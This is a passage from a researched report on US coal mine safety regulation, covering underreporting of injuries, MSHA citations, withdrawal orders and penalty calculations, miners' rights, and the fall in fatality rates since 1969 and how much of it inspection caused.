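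Neither sample represented the whole industry, but the two estimates for coal are fairly close. Both could be too low, because both methods would miss an injury that nobody wrote down and that never led to a claim.

MSHA's audits at the time were also weak. Gainer (1986) told a Senate committee, in *Mine Safety and Health Administration's (MSHA) Inspection Practices and Accident/Injury Reporting System*, that some inspectors only compared the forms MSHA had received with the operator's copies. This would catch a form lost in the mail, but not an injury the operator never reported. Some inspectors had stopped asking for medical and attendance records because companies refused to provide them, and courts had backed the companies.

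Operators also faced only small penalties for failing to report an injury. In 1986 the average penalty was $27, according to GAO, and the most common was $20.

Later checks have found larger gaps, though they are hard to compare with GAO's. UIC MINER Center's *Evaluation of the Completeness of Injury and Illness Reporting* found that MSHA's records were missing 71 percent of mining-related compensation claims in Illinois. The study included illnesses, which GAO's comparison did not. A compensation claim may also involve something that Part 50 doesn't require an operator to report, so the 71 percent figure doesn't measure how often operators broke the law.

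In another set of audits, 19 of 39 mines had failed to report injuries or had understated the work time that miners lost, according to ISHN's *MSHA audits uncover injury illness underreporting at Kentucky mine*. These mines already had poor compliance records, so the typical mine may well report injuries more fully.

Underreporting seems to be a particular problem at small mines. GAO's *Mine safety*, an earlier report from March 1987, found signs of significant underreporting there. Figures in Peters and Fotta's *Statistical Profile of Accidents at Small Underground Coal Mines* are consistent with this. From 1978 to 1980, underground coal mines with 20 or fewer employees had 0.245 deaths and 0.205 permanently disabling injuries per 200,000 hours, compared with 0.062 and 0.165 at mines with more than 50 employees. The smallest mines reported fewer disabling injuries than deaths, while large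 mines reported more than twice as many disabling injuries as deaths, which would be strange if the reports were complete. Perhaps accidents at small mines really were deadlier, but some of their disabling injuries may never have been reported to MSHA.

The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (OIG 2014) reported that two legal decisions had made it easier for MSHA to examine medical and personnel records during audits. The office still wanted MSHA to learn more about which mines underreport and which injuries they leave out. According to Claims Journal, MSHA responded that only industry-wide audits would give a fairly reliable estimate of underreporting, and that these would probably take too many resources.

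### The jump in reported injuries after 1986

Between fiscal 1986 and fiscal 1988, the injury rate in coal mining rose by 57 percent while the death rate fell by 31 percent. MSHA gives these figures for coal, per 200,000 hours worked:

| Fiscal year | All reported injuries | Nonfatal injuries with lost days | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 6.58 | 5.12 | 0.0577 |
| 1986 | 7.05 | 5.46 | 0.0519 |
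| 1987 | 9.61 | 7.19 | 0.0386 |
| 1988 | 11.05 | 8.22 | 0.0358 |
| 1989 | 10.67 | 7.96 | 0.0459 |

Mines are unlikely to have become much more dangerous and much less deadly at the same time. Landen, Fotta and colleagues (2000), in *Injuries, Illnesses, and Hazardous Exposures in the Mining Industry, 1986-1995*, think the rise in reported injuries was "probably due to clarification of reporting requirements". They found a similar pattern in all five sectors of mining, from coal to sand and gravel, so a change specific to coal mines, such as a new way of cutting coal, wouldn't explain it.

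MSHA had made several changes by then. In December 1985 it told inspectors to issue a separate citation for each unreported injury. Previously, they could combine several injuries into one citation. In December 1986 it sent every operator clearer guidelines on what to report. In April 1987 it told staff to assess how negligent each operator had been and to seek higher penalties in bad cases. Some states also began sharing their compensation records.

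The timing suggests that the guidelines caused the increase in reported injuries. Landen and colleagues count 11,860 nonfatal injuries at coal operators in calendar 1986, 16,120 in 1987 and 16,181 in 1988. Almost all of the increase came in 1987, the first year after operators received the guidelines. If reporting had improved only when MSHA began seeking higher penalties in April, the 1987 total should have been closer to 15,100. The fiscal-year rates climb more gradually partly because fiscal 1987 began in October 1986, before the guidelines went out.

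The earlier estimates of underreporting are too small to explain the whole increase. If operators had been leaving out 13 percent of injuries, complete reporting would have raised the 1986 rate from 7.05 to about 8.1, not to 11.05. The audits and the comparison with compensation claims may have missed many unreported injuries. The guidelines may also have led operators to report injuries that neither they nor the auditors had previously thought reportable. But the rate of injuries with lost days also rose by half, so the increase wasn't limited to minor injuries.

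Some of the increase in reported injuries may have been real. Peters and Fotta compared underground coal mines in 1978–80 and 1989–91 and found that the rate of permanently disabling injuries had risen by 20 percent while the death rate had fallen by 26 percent. They called the increase somewhat unexpected and the reasons "not clear". Such injuries should be harder to overlook than sprains, but better reporting could still have contributed to the increase, since the second period came after MSHA's changes.

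Luck probably also explains part of the fall in deaths. According to Deseret News' *5 Utahns died in mining accidents in 88*, MSHA attributed the national low of 1988 to fewer deaths from roof falls in underground coal mines, which dropped from 26 in 1986 to 8. Landen and colleagues count 43 deaths at coal operators in 1988, but 62 the next year.

Better reporting is still the most likely explanation for most of the jump in reported injuries, though nobody has measured the exact share. Clearer rules probably did more than stricter checking. Injury rates from before and after 1987 reflect different reporting standards, so comparing them could easily make it look as though MSHA's reforms made mines more dangerous.

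### Why deaths are harder to hide

Union and nonunion mines may also differ in how completely they report injuries. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared underground mines producing bituminous coal, the most common kind, from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had fewer deaths and traumatic injuries but reported more minor injuries, and so more injuries overall. Morantz thinks a difference in reporting is a more likely explanation than a real difference in minor injuries, since the extra injuries were of the kinds that are easiest to leave out of reports.

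Morantz describes a 1982 study by the National Research Council in which union mines also appeared at first to have more disabling injuries. The difference disappeared when the researchers used a narrower measure that left out many injuries from handling materials, slipping and bumping into things, which they expected mines to report least consistently.

A supervisor can often argue that a minor injury needed only first aid, or give the miner lighter work and not record the injury. The miner may go along with this. The Department of Labor OIG found that some operators had policies and practices that might discourage miners from reporting injuries, and that MSHA had issued no guidance about them. A bonus for a crew with no injuries, for example, would give an injured miner's crewmates a reason to want the injury to go unreported.

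Deaths are much harder to leave unreported. The first-aid exception doesn't apply to them, and the operator has to call MSHA within 15 minutes. Other miners usually know what happened, a doctor or coroner has to certify the death, and the family will ask questions. An operator would need help from many people to hide a death, and they have no reason to give it.

Even death counts depend on definitions. Landen and colleagues note that MSHA leaves out deaths away from mine property, which another federal count includes. But such a difference is easier to find and correct than an unrecorded injury.

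Deaths are too rare to be used to compare individual mines. At the death rates of fiscal 2024 and 2025, a coal mine with 71 full-time miners, about the average size, would average one death every 80 to 165 years. A dangerous mine could easily operate for decades without one. To identify such a mine before a miner dies, MSHA needs reports of injuries and near misses, even though operators can leave these unreported more easily than deaths.

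## Orders to withdraw miners, fines and miners' own rights

Sections 104, 107 and 110 of the *Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* let MSHA cite operators, order people out of a mine and set fines, and each of these actions has its own legal test.

### From a citation to a withdrawal order

The mildest enforcement action is a citation. An inspector who believes an operator has broken the Act or a safety standard must describe the violation in writing and set a reasonable time to correct it. MSHA tells inspectors to consider first how much danger the miners are in. MSHA issued 35,016 citations and orders at coal mines in fiscal 2025, or about 40 per mine.

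The inspector also decides whether the violation is "significant and substantial" (S&S). This finding doesn't stop work on its own, but some later steps require it. Under the Review Commission's test, a violation is S&S if it breaches a safety or health standard and contributes to a distinct hazard. The hazard must be reasonably likely to cause an injury or illness, and that injury or illness must be reasonably likely to be serious.

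The likelihood of injury is often the hardest part to prove. In one case the Commission accepted that a violation involving an explosion hazard wasn't "significant and substantial" (S&S), because methane levels were low and unlikely to reach the explosive range. But operators usually can't avoid an S&S finding by pointing to backup protection. In 1995 an appeals court held that a fire can seriously endanger miners even in a mine with a fire suppression system.

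If the operator hasn't fixed a cited violation by the deadline, the inspector can allow more time or issue a withdrawal order. Under a withdrawal order, everyone must leave the affected area except the people needed to fix the violation and a few others, such as public officials on duty. The violation doesn't have to be "significant and substantial" (S&S). According to MSHA, operators correct the vast majority of violations in time.

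The law is stricter when a violation results from an "unwarrantable failure" to comply, which the Commission defines as "aggravated conduct constituting more than ordinary negligence". For example, a manager might have known about a serious hazard and left it for days. If the violation is also S&S, the inspector records the unwarrantable failure in a citation. If an inspector finds another unwarrantable failure at the mine within 90 days, miners must leave the affected area at once. After that, each similar violation brings another withdrawal order until an inspection finds no similar violations.

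An operator can also face withdrawal orders for a pattern of S&S violations. MSHA reviews mines' records for such a pattern at least once a year. In one case before FMSHRC, MSHA based its notice of a pattern partly on 24 alleged S&S violations in twelve months that contributed to the danger of falling rock. If an inspector finds another S&S violation within 90 days of the notice, MSHA issues a withdrawal order. Each later S&S violation leads to another order until an inspection of the entire mine finds none. The law firm Ogletree Deakins considers it extremely difficult to keep a mine running under these conditions.

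For an imminent danger, the inspector can skip all of these steps. A danger is imminent if a condition or practice could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. The operator needn't have broken a rule, since the danger may have a natural cause. The inspector decides how far the danger extends and orders people out of that area immediately. MSHA doesn't allow inspectors to use these orders simply to control what happens at a mine.

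### Review comes after the miners have left

An operator has 30 days to contest an order, but must obey it in the meantime. The Commission can suspend most withdrawal orders before it makes a final decision, but only after a hearing. The operator must show that it will probably win, and the suspension must not put miners at risk. Neither the Commission nor a court can grant temporary relief from an imminent danger order.

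An operator may lose production because of an order that the Commission later overturns. Delaying the order until a hearing would be worse, because miners would have to keep working under a bad roof in the meantime.

### How MSHA calculates a fine

MSHA usually sets fines with a points system. According to eCFR's *Criteria and Procedures for Proposed Assessment of Civil Penalties* (2026), an operator can get up to 25 points for the size of its business, 45 for its history of violations, 50 for negligence and 88 for the gravity of the violation. A table converts the total to a fine, from $168 for 60 points or fewer to $90,649 for 140 or more. Over most of that range, adding ten points more than doubles the fine.

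MSHA reduces the fine by 10 percent if the operator corrects the violation on time. It may also reduce a fine that would threaten the operator's ability to stay in business, but the operator has to provide the evidence.

Some violations have their own maximum fines. An operator that misses a deadline to correct a violation can be fined up to $9,820 a day. The maximum is $332,376 for a "flagrant" violation, which is a reckless or repeated failure to deal with a known violation that could kill or seriously injure someone. These amounts normally rise with inflation every year, but they stayed the same in 2026 because a lapse in government funding had prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing price data for October 2025 (AIHA, 2026).

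Section 110 also sets criminal penalties. An operator that willfully violates a safety standard faces up to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine for a first conviction. Company directors and managers who knowingly authorize a violation can be personally liable. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a required record faces up to five years in prison, so falsifying a safety check can bring a longer sentence than a first willful safety violation.

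### Missing roof bolts, treated three ways

Suppose an inspector finds two miners working under a stretch of roof that has none of the bolts the mine's roof control plan requires. A roof fall could kill them. The mine produces 600,000 tons of coal a year and belongs to a company that produces 5 million. Inspectors found 60 violations at the mine in 100 inspection days over the past 15 months.

The tables in MSHA's *Determination of penalty amount; regular assessment* give this operator 21 points for size and 5 for its overall history. The total is 98 points if none of the 60 violations involved roof support, the manager had a partial excuse, and a roof fall is reasonably likely. The fine is then $3,538, or $3,184 if the operator installs the bolts by the deadline.

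Now suppose that 15 of those violations were of the same roof standard, and that an inspector cited one of them last month as an S&S unwarrantable failure. This time the manager knew about the missing bolts and had no excuse. The repeated violations add 12 points and the greater negligence adds 15. The fine rises to $30,670, and if the inspector finds another unwarrantable failure, the miners have to leave.

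Finally, suppose that in the first roof violation the rock is also cracking above the miners. The inspector orders them out because of the imminent danger and also cites the missing bolts. A fall is now highly likely, which adds 10 points to the original 98.

To estimate the cost of stopping work, assume that the mine has two working sections, operates 250 days a year and sells its coal for $80 a ton. Each section then produces 1,200 tons a day, worth $96,000.

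| How the inspector treats the missing bolts | Points | Fine before any reduction | Coal not mined if the section stops for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offense, with a deadline | 98 | $3,538 | Little or none if the repair is quick |
| Repeated offense, with a withdrawal order | 125 | $30,670 | $96,000 |
| Imminent danger, first offense | 108 | $7,872 | $96,000 |

The operator doesn't lose the full $96,000, because it can mine the coal later and may save on power and supplies. But losing even a third of that amount would cost it more than any of the three fines.

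The fine for the imminent danger is also much smaller than the fine for the repeated offense, although the imminent danger puts miners at greater risk. Fines depend heavily on the operator's past violations and negligence. MSHA relies on the withdrawal order to get miners away from the danger.

MSHA could go further and treat the repeated offense as flagrant if the operator had committed two earlier S&S unwarrantable failures under the same standard within 15 months. The earlier violations wouldn't have to involve the same hazard. In MSHA's example, two violations for badly spaced roof bolts count toward a flagrant violation for cutting a passage too wide.

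### Higher fines and a backlog of contests

Fines used to be much lower. From 1998 the maximum was $55,000, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, and the "single penalty", a flat fine for less serious violations, was $55. After the disasters of 2006, the MINER Act created a category of flagrant violations, with fines of up to $220,000, and set minimum fines of $2,000 or $4,000 for unwarrantable failures, depending on the type of citation or order. MSHA put these changes into effect in March 2007 with its *Criteria and Procedures for Proposed Assessment of Civil Penalties* (2007), which also raised fines for most other violations, especially serious and repeated ones.

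The effect on coal operators was large:

| Fiscal year | Coal citations and orders | Fines assessed | Average per citation or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 76,984 | $26.7 million | $347 |
| 2008 | 104,134 | $120.6 million | $1,158 |
| 2025 | 35,016 | $29.1 million | $831 |

Between 2006 and 2008, the number of citations and orders rose by 35 percent while the average fine more than tripled. Total fines in 2025 were close to the 2006 total, but MSHA now has far fewer coal mines to inspect, so the similar totals don't show that it has gone back to the lower fines of 2006. MSHA issued about one citation or order for every two coal miners in both 1984 and 2025, although the number of mines fell by more than four-fifths between those years.

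The average fine has also fallen since 2008, probably in part because S&S violations dropped from 32 to 18 percent of the total. These averages are not adjusted for inflation.

Operators responded to the higher fines by contesting many more of them. Joseph Main, the head of MSHA, told Congress in *Statement of Joseph A. Main* (2010) that operators of all kinds of mines had contested 7 percent of violations in 2006 and 27 percent in 2009. The violations contested in 2009 accounted for 66 percent of the fines by dollar value. By February 2010, about 82,000 violations and $210 million in fines were awaiting a decision. Contested cases that ended in 2009 had taken an average of 587 days from the citation, up from 374 days in 2006.

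The Commission had only ten judges. Its chair reported in *Reducing the Growing Backlog of Contested Mine Safety Cases* (Jordan 2010) that the average judge had 746 cases, up from 176 a few years earlier. More than 90 percent of cases settled, but a judge still had to approve each settlement. MSHA had added to the backlog in 2008 by suspending most of the early meetings at which operators could settle a dispute before it reached the Commission.

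Contesting a violation also helped operators because only final violations count toward their history. If the 15 earlier roof violations in the example were still under contest, the fine for the repeated offense would be $9,239 instead of $30,670. The rules at the time also counted only final violations toward a pattern, so a mine with enough pending cases could avoid pattern status. Cecil Roberts, president of the United Mine Workers, complained that the system rewarded operators who contested violations, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA*.

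The mining industry replied that inspectors were overreaching and left companies little choice but to contest citations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Funds Offered to Trim FMSHRC Backlog* (2010). Main said that MSHA and the Commission threw out only about 0.5 percent of citations and orders. This is good evidence that the violations were usually real, but it doesn't fully answer the industry, because most disputes were about how serious the violation was or how negligent the operator had been, and those findings largely determine the fine.

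By July 2010 the backlog had passed 17,000 cases. Congress provided $22 million to reduce it, with $18.2 million for the Department of Labor and $3.8 million for the Commission, according to their *Case Backlog Reduction Project Joint Operating Plan* (2010). Main thought the delays had severely weakened fines as a deterrent but hadn't affected MSHA's ability to make operators fix hazards. Operators still had to meet deadlines and obey withdrawal orders while their cases were pending.

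### What miners can do

Miners see much more of a mine than inspectors do. A mine that works two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year operates for 4,000 hours, while inspectors spend an average of 224 hours at a coal mine. Miners also know what a place looked like before the inspector arrived, and whether anyone actually did the recorded safety checks.

Under section 103(g), a miners' representative who has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or an imminent danger can request an inspection, and MSHA must inspect as soon as possible. If the mine has no representative, a miner can make the request directly. The request must be written and signed, but MSHA removes the names before giving the operator a copy. If the inspector finds no violation or danger, MSHA must send written notice to the person who made the request.

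Miners can also report a hazard in writing before or during any inspection. If the inspector decides not to issue a citation, the miners can ask for an informal review and a written explanation. This gives them some protection against a careless or overly friendly inspector.

Miners choose their own representative, who doesn't need to file the usual paperwork with MSHA before joining an inspection. One employee can join without losing wages. A representative can point out hazards off the inspector's route, and can later challenge a deadline for fixing a violation as too long.

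Miners might still keep quiet if a withdrawal order would cost them their pay. Section 111 therefore requires the operator to pay miners idled by an order for the rest of the shift, and for up to four hours of the next shift if the order is still in force. They keep this money even if the Commission overturns the order. If the order was for violating a safety standard and becomes final, the operator owes them pay for the time they lost, up to a week.

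Miners may also fear losing their jobs. Section 105(c) prohibits an operator from firing or otherwise punishing a miner for complaining about safety to MSHA or the operator. According to MSHA, it also protects miners who refuse to do something unsafe. A miner has 60 days to file a complaint, and MSHA must start investigating within 15 days of receiving it. If MSHA finds that the complaint isn't frivolous and applies to the Commission, the Commission must order the operator to reinstate the miner immediately while the case continues. This matters because few miners could afford to wait a year or more without wages for a decision.

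If MSHA decides the operator did nothing wrong, the miner can still take the case to the Commission, and the operator must pay the miner's reasonable legal costs if it loses. These protections matter most at very small mines. When only five people work underground, the operator can often guess who complained, even if MSHA keeps the name secret.

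## How much safer coal mining became

The first premise of the argument is that coal mining became much safer after 1969. MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* gives the number of deaths and the number of miners for every year, which is enough for a first test. From 1965 to 1969, 1,228 miners died. The workforces of those five years add up to 701,059, so the fatality rate was

1,228 ÷ 701,059 × 100,000 = 175 deaths per 100,000 miners per year.

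The same calculation for other periods gives:

| Years | Deaths | Average number of miners | Deaths per 100,000 miners per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911–1915 | 12,583 | 739,200 | 340 |
| 1936–1940 | 6,326 | 557,700 | 227 |
| 1946–1950 | 4,353 | 485,900 | 179 |
| 1955–1959 | 1,997 | 240,700 | 166 |
| 1965–1969 | 1,228 | 140,200 | 175 |
| 1970–1974 | 862 | 156,600 | 110 |
| 1975–1979 | 685 | 239,800 | 57 |
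| 1985–1989 | 341 | 177,200 | 38 |
| 1995–1999 | 180 | 124,300 | 29 |
| 2021–2025 | 49 | 65,000 | 15 |

The rate almost halved between 1911–1915 and 1946–1950, then improved little over the next twenty years. It dipped to 150 in the early 1950s but was back at 174 in the early 1960s. It fell by two-thirds in the decade after 1969, and more slowly after that. At the rate of 1965–1969, about 570 miners would have died from 2021 to 2025 instead of 49.

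The flat stretch before 1969 also appears in other measures. *Injury Experience in Coal Mining, 1969*, a Bureau of Mines report (Moyer and McNair 1973), adjusts the death rate for the number of days miners worked. On that basis, there were 2.56 deaths per thousand full-year workers in 1946–1950 and 2.57 in 1961–1965. The rate of nonfatal injuries that kept miners off work also barely changed, from 41.1 per million hours in 1959 to 41.8 in 1969.

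A single year is a poor baseline. The rate was 231 in 1968 (the year of the Farmington explosion), 152 in 1969 and 180 in 1970, so measuring the Coal Act's record from 1968 shows a much larger improvement than measuring it from 1969.

### Deaths per miner, per hour and per ton

Between 1946–1950 and 1965–1969, yearly deaths fell by 72 percent, but the workforce shrank by 71 percent and the death rate per miner hardly changed. The last two decades of the steady decline in deaths that Levine found before 1969 were therefore mostly due to there being fewer miners. In the 1970s the workforce grew, so the fall in deaths understated the improvement in safety. Between 1965–1969 and 1975–1979, yearly deaths fell by 44 percent, while the death rate per miner fell by 67 percent.

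Deaths per miner is a better measure, but the definition of a miner has changed. MSHA's table includes office workers from 1973 onward, which lowers the rate slightly because they face little danger. Moyer and McNair count 2,640 office workers at coal mines in 1969, and including them would reduce that year's rate only from 152 to 149. The 1969 workforce figure was also the average number of people at work on days when mines were open. It left out absent miners, so the rate was somewhat higher than a payroll count would give.

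A rate per miner also doesn't account for how long each miner works. Measuring deaths per hour worked corrects for this, but it makes little difference when comparing 1969 with today, because the average miner worked roughly 1,800 hours a year in both periods.

Deaths per ton is useful for comparing coal with other fuels, but it can fall without the work getting safer. If a new machine doubles a miner's output and the danger stays the same, deaths per ton fall by half. Something like this happened between 1946–1950 and 1965–1969, when deaths per million tons fell by about 70 percent, from 1.47 to 0.45, while deaths per miner barely changed.

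MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026) has recent figures by fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Dividing its death counts by its rates gives the hours worked, so all four measures can be set beside those for 1969:

| Measure | 1969 | Fiscal 2021–2025, yearly average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 203 | 10 | 95% |
| Deaths per 100,000 miners | 152 | 15 | 90% |
| Deaths per million hours | 0.85 | 0.08 | 90% |
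| Deaths per million tons | 0.36 | 0.018 | 95% |

This comparison is, if anything, hard on the later period, because 1969 had fewer deaths than any earlier year on record.

Injury rates are much less reliable than death rates over long periods. The National Mining Association (2024), the industry's trade group, lists 11,812 coal mining injuries in 1970 and 22,723 in 1980. The larger workforce explains most of that increase, but injuries per miner still rose by about 10 percent while deaths per miner fell by 71 percent. The jump in reported injuries from 1986 to 1988 distorts the series further.

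### Explosions and deaths one at a time

MSHA counts an accident as a disaster if it kills at least five people. By MSHA's count, coal mines had 305 disasters from 1901 to 1925, 147 in the next 25 years, 35 from 1951 to 1975 and 18 since then. Most of that decline came before the Coal Act.

Disasters prompted much of the legislation but caused only a small share of the deaths. In the 1960s, 13 disasters killed 239 people, or 9 percent of the 2,662 miners who died. 1969 was only the seventh year since 1876 without a disaster, but 203 people still died. Falls of rock or coal from the roof, face or walls caused 52 percent of the deaths underground that year. Haulage (moving coal, people and supplies) caused another 22 percent.

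Without any disasters, the rate in the 1960s would have been 159 instead of 174. The drop to 57 in the late 1970s must therefore have come mainly from fewer ordinary accidents.

Ordinary accidents still kill miners in much the same way as before. *Powered Haulage Fatalities in Appalachian Coal Mines* (Myers, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the death of a 33-year-old truck operator at a West Virginia surface mine in July 2024. She was walking to her parked truck when the bucket of a front-end loader struck her, and she died eleven days later. Haulage accidents killed four people at Appalachian coal mines that year.

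Now that these deaths are less common, a single explosion has a much larger effect on the yearly rate. The 2010 explosion at Upper Big Branch killed 29 miners (Tate, 2026, *Truck driver's death in Harlan County is Kentucky's 2nd coal mining fatality*). That year's rate was 35 per 100,000. Without the explosion it would have been 14, about the same as in 2009 and 2011.

The rate rose from 20 in 2005 to 38 in 2006. *Underground Coal Mining Disasters and Fatalities* (Kowalski-Trakofler, Alexander and colleagues, 2009) traces 19 of the 47 deaths in 2006 to three underground accidents, including the 12 deaths at Sago. Without them the rate would have been 23, and the remaining increase of five deaths over 2005 could easily be chance.

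The rate for 2006 also depends on which count of workers is used. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Coal mining fatalities* (2008) gives 49.5 deaths per 100,000 workers for the same 47 deaths. That implies a workforce of about 95,000, compared with almost 123,000 in MSHA's table. Mixing the two sources could make mining look nearly a third more or less dangerous from one year to the next.

The low death rate of recent years is good evidence that trucks and roof falls have become less dangerous, since these kill someone in most years. It is weaker evidence about explosions, which are rarer. A single explosion as deadly as Upper Big Branch would have raised the 2021–2025 rate from 15 to 24. Similarly, a few years without a severe accident would be weak evidence that AI developers had severe risks under control.

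### The shift to surface mining

Surface mining is safer than underground mining, so the overall rate could have fallen just because more of the work moved to the surface. The shift looks large when measured in tons. Excluding the small anthracite industry, underground mines produced 62 percent of US coal in 1969. They produced 41 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to preliminary figures in MSHA's *Number of Operator Injuries, Injury-Incidence Rates, Average Number of Employees, Employee Hours* (2026).

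But hours worked are a better measure of miners' exposure to danger than tons produced, and underground mines' share of hours fell less than their share of output. They accounted for 79 percent of the hours at producing mines in 1969 and 65 percent in early 2026. Strip miners, who remove the rock above a coal seam and dig from the surface, now produce almost three times as much coal per hour as underground miners, so a large shift in output requires only a modest shift in labor.

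A better test is to compare deaths in each kind of workplace. *Number and Rate of Coal Operator Mining Fatalities*, a federal chart, gives separate underground and surface rates for 1997 to 2006. Moyer and McNair's figures for 1969 allow a similar division. With a full-time year taken as 2,000 hours, the rates are:

| Where miners worked | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, 1969 | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, 1997–2006 |
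|---|---|---|
| Underground | 196 | 49 |
| On the surface | 126 | 17 |
| Both, with the actual mix of work | 171 | 32 |

In 1969, 64 percent of all hours were underground and 36 percent were on the surface, including hours at coal-cleaning plants. Applying those shares to the later rates shows what the overall rate would have been if the mix of work had never changed:

0.64 × 49 + 0.36 × 17 = about 37.5 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers.

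With the mix of surface and underground work held fixed, the rate still falls by 78 percent, compared with the actual fall of 81 percent. Both kinds of work became far safer, and surface work improved more in percentage terms.

The two periods are not perfectly comparable, partly because the later figures leave out contractors. The choice of 1969 is a bigger concern because there was no disaster that year, so underground mining looked safer than it usually was and the shift to surface mining seems less important. Another way to do the calculation is to keep the old death rates and change only the mix of work to that of 1997–2006. This lowers the overall rate by 7 percent starting from 1969, or by 17 percent starting from 1968, which includes the Farmington disaster, assuming hours were divided as they were in 1969. Even the larger figure leaves most of the decline unexplained.

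### Deaths in 2025 and 2026

Eight coal miners died in 2025 out of a workforce of 62,246, a rate of 12.9 per 100,000. MSHA counted five deaths in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. With so few deaths, shifting the year by three months can change the rate a lot, so neither figure is strong evidence about the trend.

The longer record suggests that progress has stalled. The death rate was 14 in 2011–2015, 13 in 2016–2020 and 15 in 2021–2025, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. Coal mining also remains much more dangerous than most work. In 2021, the rate for all private industry was 3.8 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The equivalent rate for coal, calculated from MSHA's data on hours worked, was about 17 over fiscal 2021 to 2025, more than four times as high.

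Deaths in mines of every kind rose from 28 in 2024 to 33 in 2025, according to North American Mining's *MSHA reported 33 fatalities in 2025* (2026). The 2025 total excludes three deaths judged unrelated to mining. Meanwhile, the injury rate for all mining fell from 1.82 to 1.74 per 200,000 hours, a ten-year low, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mining Injury Rate Hit Low in 2025 During Coal Production Push* (2026). The two measures can move in opposite directions for a year even when the reporting rules don't change.

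At least five coal miners died in West Virginia and Kentucky alone between January and mid-November 2026. *2026 Injury Statistics* (West Virginia Office of Miners' Health, Safety and Training, 2026) lists two deaths in West Virginia by late August, both at underground mines. A third West Virginia miner died in October at the American Eagle mine, according to *Kanawha County Coal Mine Fatality Is First In 6 Months* (Douglas, 2026). Tate reported that a 25-year-old truck driver who died in November was the second coal miner to die in Kentucky that year.

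### A faster fall than the old trend

The first premise holds because coal mining became about ten times safer per hour worked, and neither the shrinking workforce nor the shift to surface mining can account for most of the improvement.

The death rate fell further in the 1970s than a delayed return to the earlier trend would explain. From 1911–1915 to 1946–1950, the rate per miner fell by about 1.8 percent a year, but progress then stopped for twenty years. If the rate had kept falling at the earlier pace throughout, it would have reached about 105 by 1975–1979. The actual rate was 57. Something changed around 1970, but death rates for the whole industry aren't enough to determine what.

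## How much of the fall in deaths inspection caused

The argument's second premise is that unannounced inspection and compulsory reporting caused a substantial part of the gain in safety. But coal mining was changing in other ways too. Operators bought new machines, the Bureau of Mines published research, miners received more training, unions pushed for safer work, accidents raised insurance costs, and many small mines closed. Even if the Coal Act saved lives, it could have done so mainly through its technical standards rather than inspection.

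### Explanations other than the law

New machinery arrived too early to explain a sudden drop in deaths around 1970. Machines loaded less than a tenth of underground coal in 1930 and nearly two-thirds in 1948. In 1951 the Bureau of Mines found that mechanized mining carried a considerably higher risk of roof falls than loading by hand. Machines needed the space where miners would have set wooden posts, and their noise drowned out the sounds of a roof about to fall.

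Roof bolts were meant to prevent roof falls, and operators adopted them quickly. But Mark's *The Introduction of Roof Bolting to U.S. Underground Coal Mines (1948-1960)* reports that the death rate from roof falls had risen by the end of the 1950s, and that bolts took another decade to clearly save lives. The Bureau had promoted bolts partly because they allowed wider rooms and faster haulage. Operators may have used some of the added roof strength to mine more coal instead of making the work safer.

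Insurance gave operators a reason to prevent accidents long before 1969. By 1925, eleven states offered cheaper workers' compensation insurance to mines that spread rock dust, a powder that keeps coal dust from exploding. Mark thinks such incentives may have done more to spread the practice than science or legislation. But the death rate barely changed in the 1950s and 1960s, when operators also had to pay for accidents.

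Training probably doesn't explain the early improvement, since Congress didn't require it until 1977. Unions helped bring about the Coal Act, but Morantz found no evidence in earlier studies that union mines were safer than nonunion mines in the 1970s and 1980s.

The closing of small mines certainly helped. In 1968, mines with 15 or fewer employees accounted for 10 percent of the hours worked underground but 31 percent of the deaths from roof falls, according to Mark (2024), in *The Road to Zero*. If all of them had closed and the larger mines had stayed just as dangerous, the death rate from roof falls would have dropped by about a quarter:

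1 − (0.69 ÷ 0.90) = 0.23.

By 1975–76 it had dropped by two-thirds. The law also caused some of the closures. *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* (Henderson, 1976) found that the Coal Act drove more small mines out of business.

### Which roof falls stopped killing miners

Roof falls caused half of all deaths underground, so they are a good place to look for the effect of the law. Mark, who works for MSHA, read the government's reports on fatal roof falls and sorted them by cause. Some happened because people had blatantly broken well-known safety principles, usually by going under roof that nobody had supported yet. The others happened because the available bolts, machines or plans weren't good enough. At mines with more than 15 employees, the numbers were:

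| Cause of the fatal roof fall | 1968 | 1975–76, yearly average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant violation of basic principles | 32 | about 9.5 | 70% |
| Inadequate technology | 23 | about 17.5 | 24% |

The underground workforce grew by almost half between 1968 and 1975–76. If the workforce at the larger mines grew at the same rate, falls caused by blatant violations became about 80 percent less frequent per miner, and those caused by inadequate technology about 50 percent.

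We would expect this pattern if enforcement was working, because inspectors can stop crews from walking under unsupported roof but can't invent better roof bolts. The victims in 1968 included foremen and a miner with 40 years' experience, so ignorance doesn't explain the earlier deaths. The industry journal *Coal Age* had written in 1960 that most mines could more than halve their accidents from falling rock by applying known principles.

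The history of roof control plans also suggests that compulsion mattered. The Bureau of Mines had urged operators to adopt these plans since the 1920s. It counted the mines that had them, and found that few followed them. The Coal Act required every underground mine to have a plan and had inspectors enforce it. The advice was decades old by then, so its content can't explain why deaths fell when they did.

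Better equipment also contributed. Between 1968 and 1973, mine operators increased the number of roof bolts per ton of coal by at least 40 percent. From 1972 the Bureau required steel canopies to protect machine operators from falling rock. The Bureau had estimated that cabs and canopies could have prevented 38 percent of the deaths from roof and wall falls between 1966 and 1972. By the end of 1974, only half of the machines that needed canopies had them.

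Mark's sorting covers only one type of accident, and it required judgments about whom or what to blame. But 1968 doesn't seem to have been unusual. A study of accidents from 1966 to 1970 found that only 27 percent of roof fall victims had been complying with federal rules.

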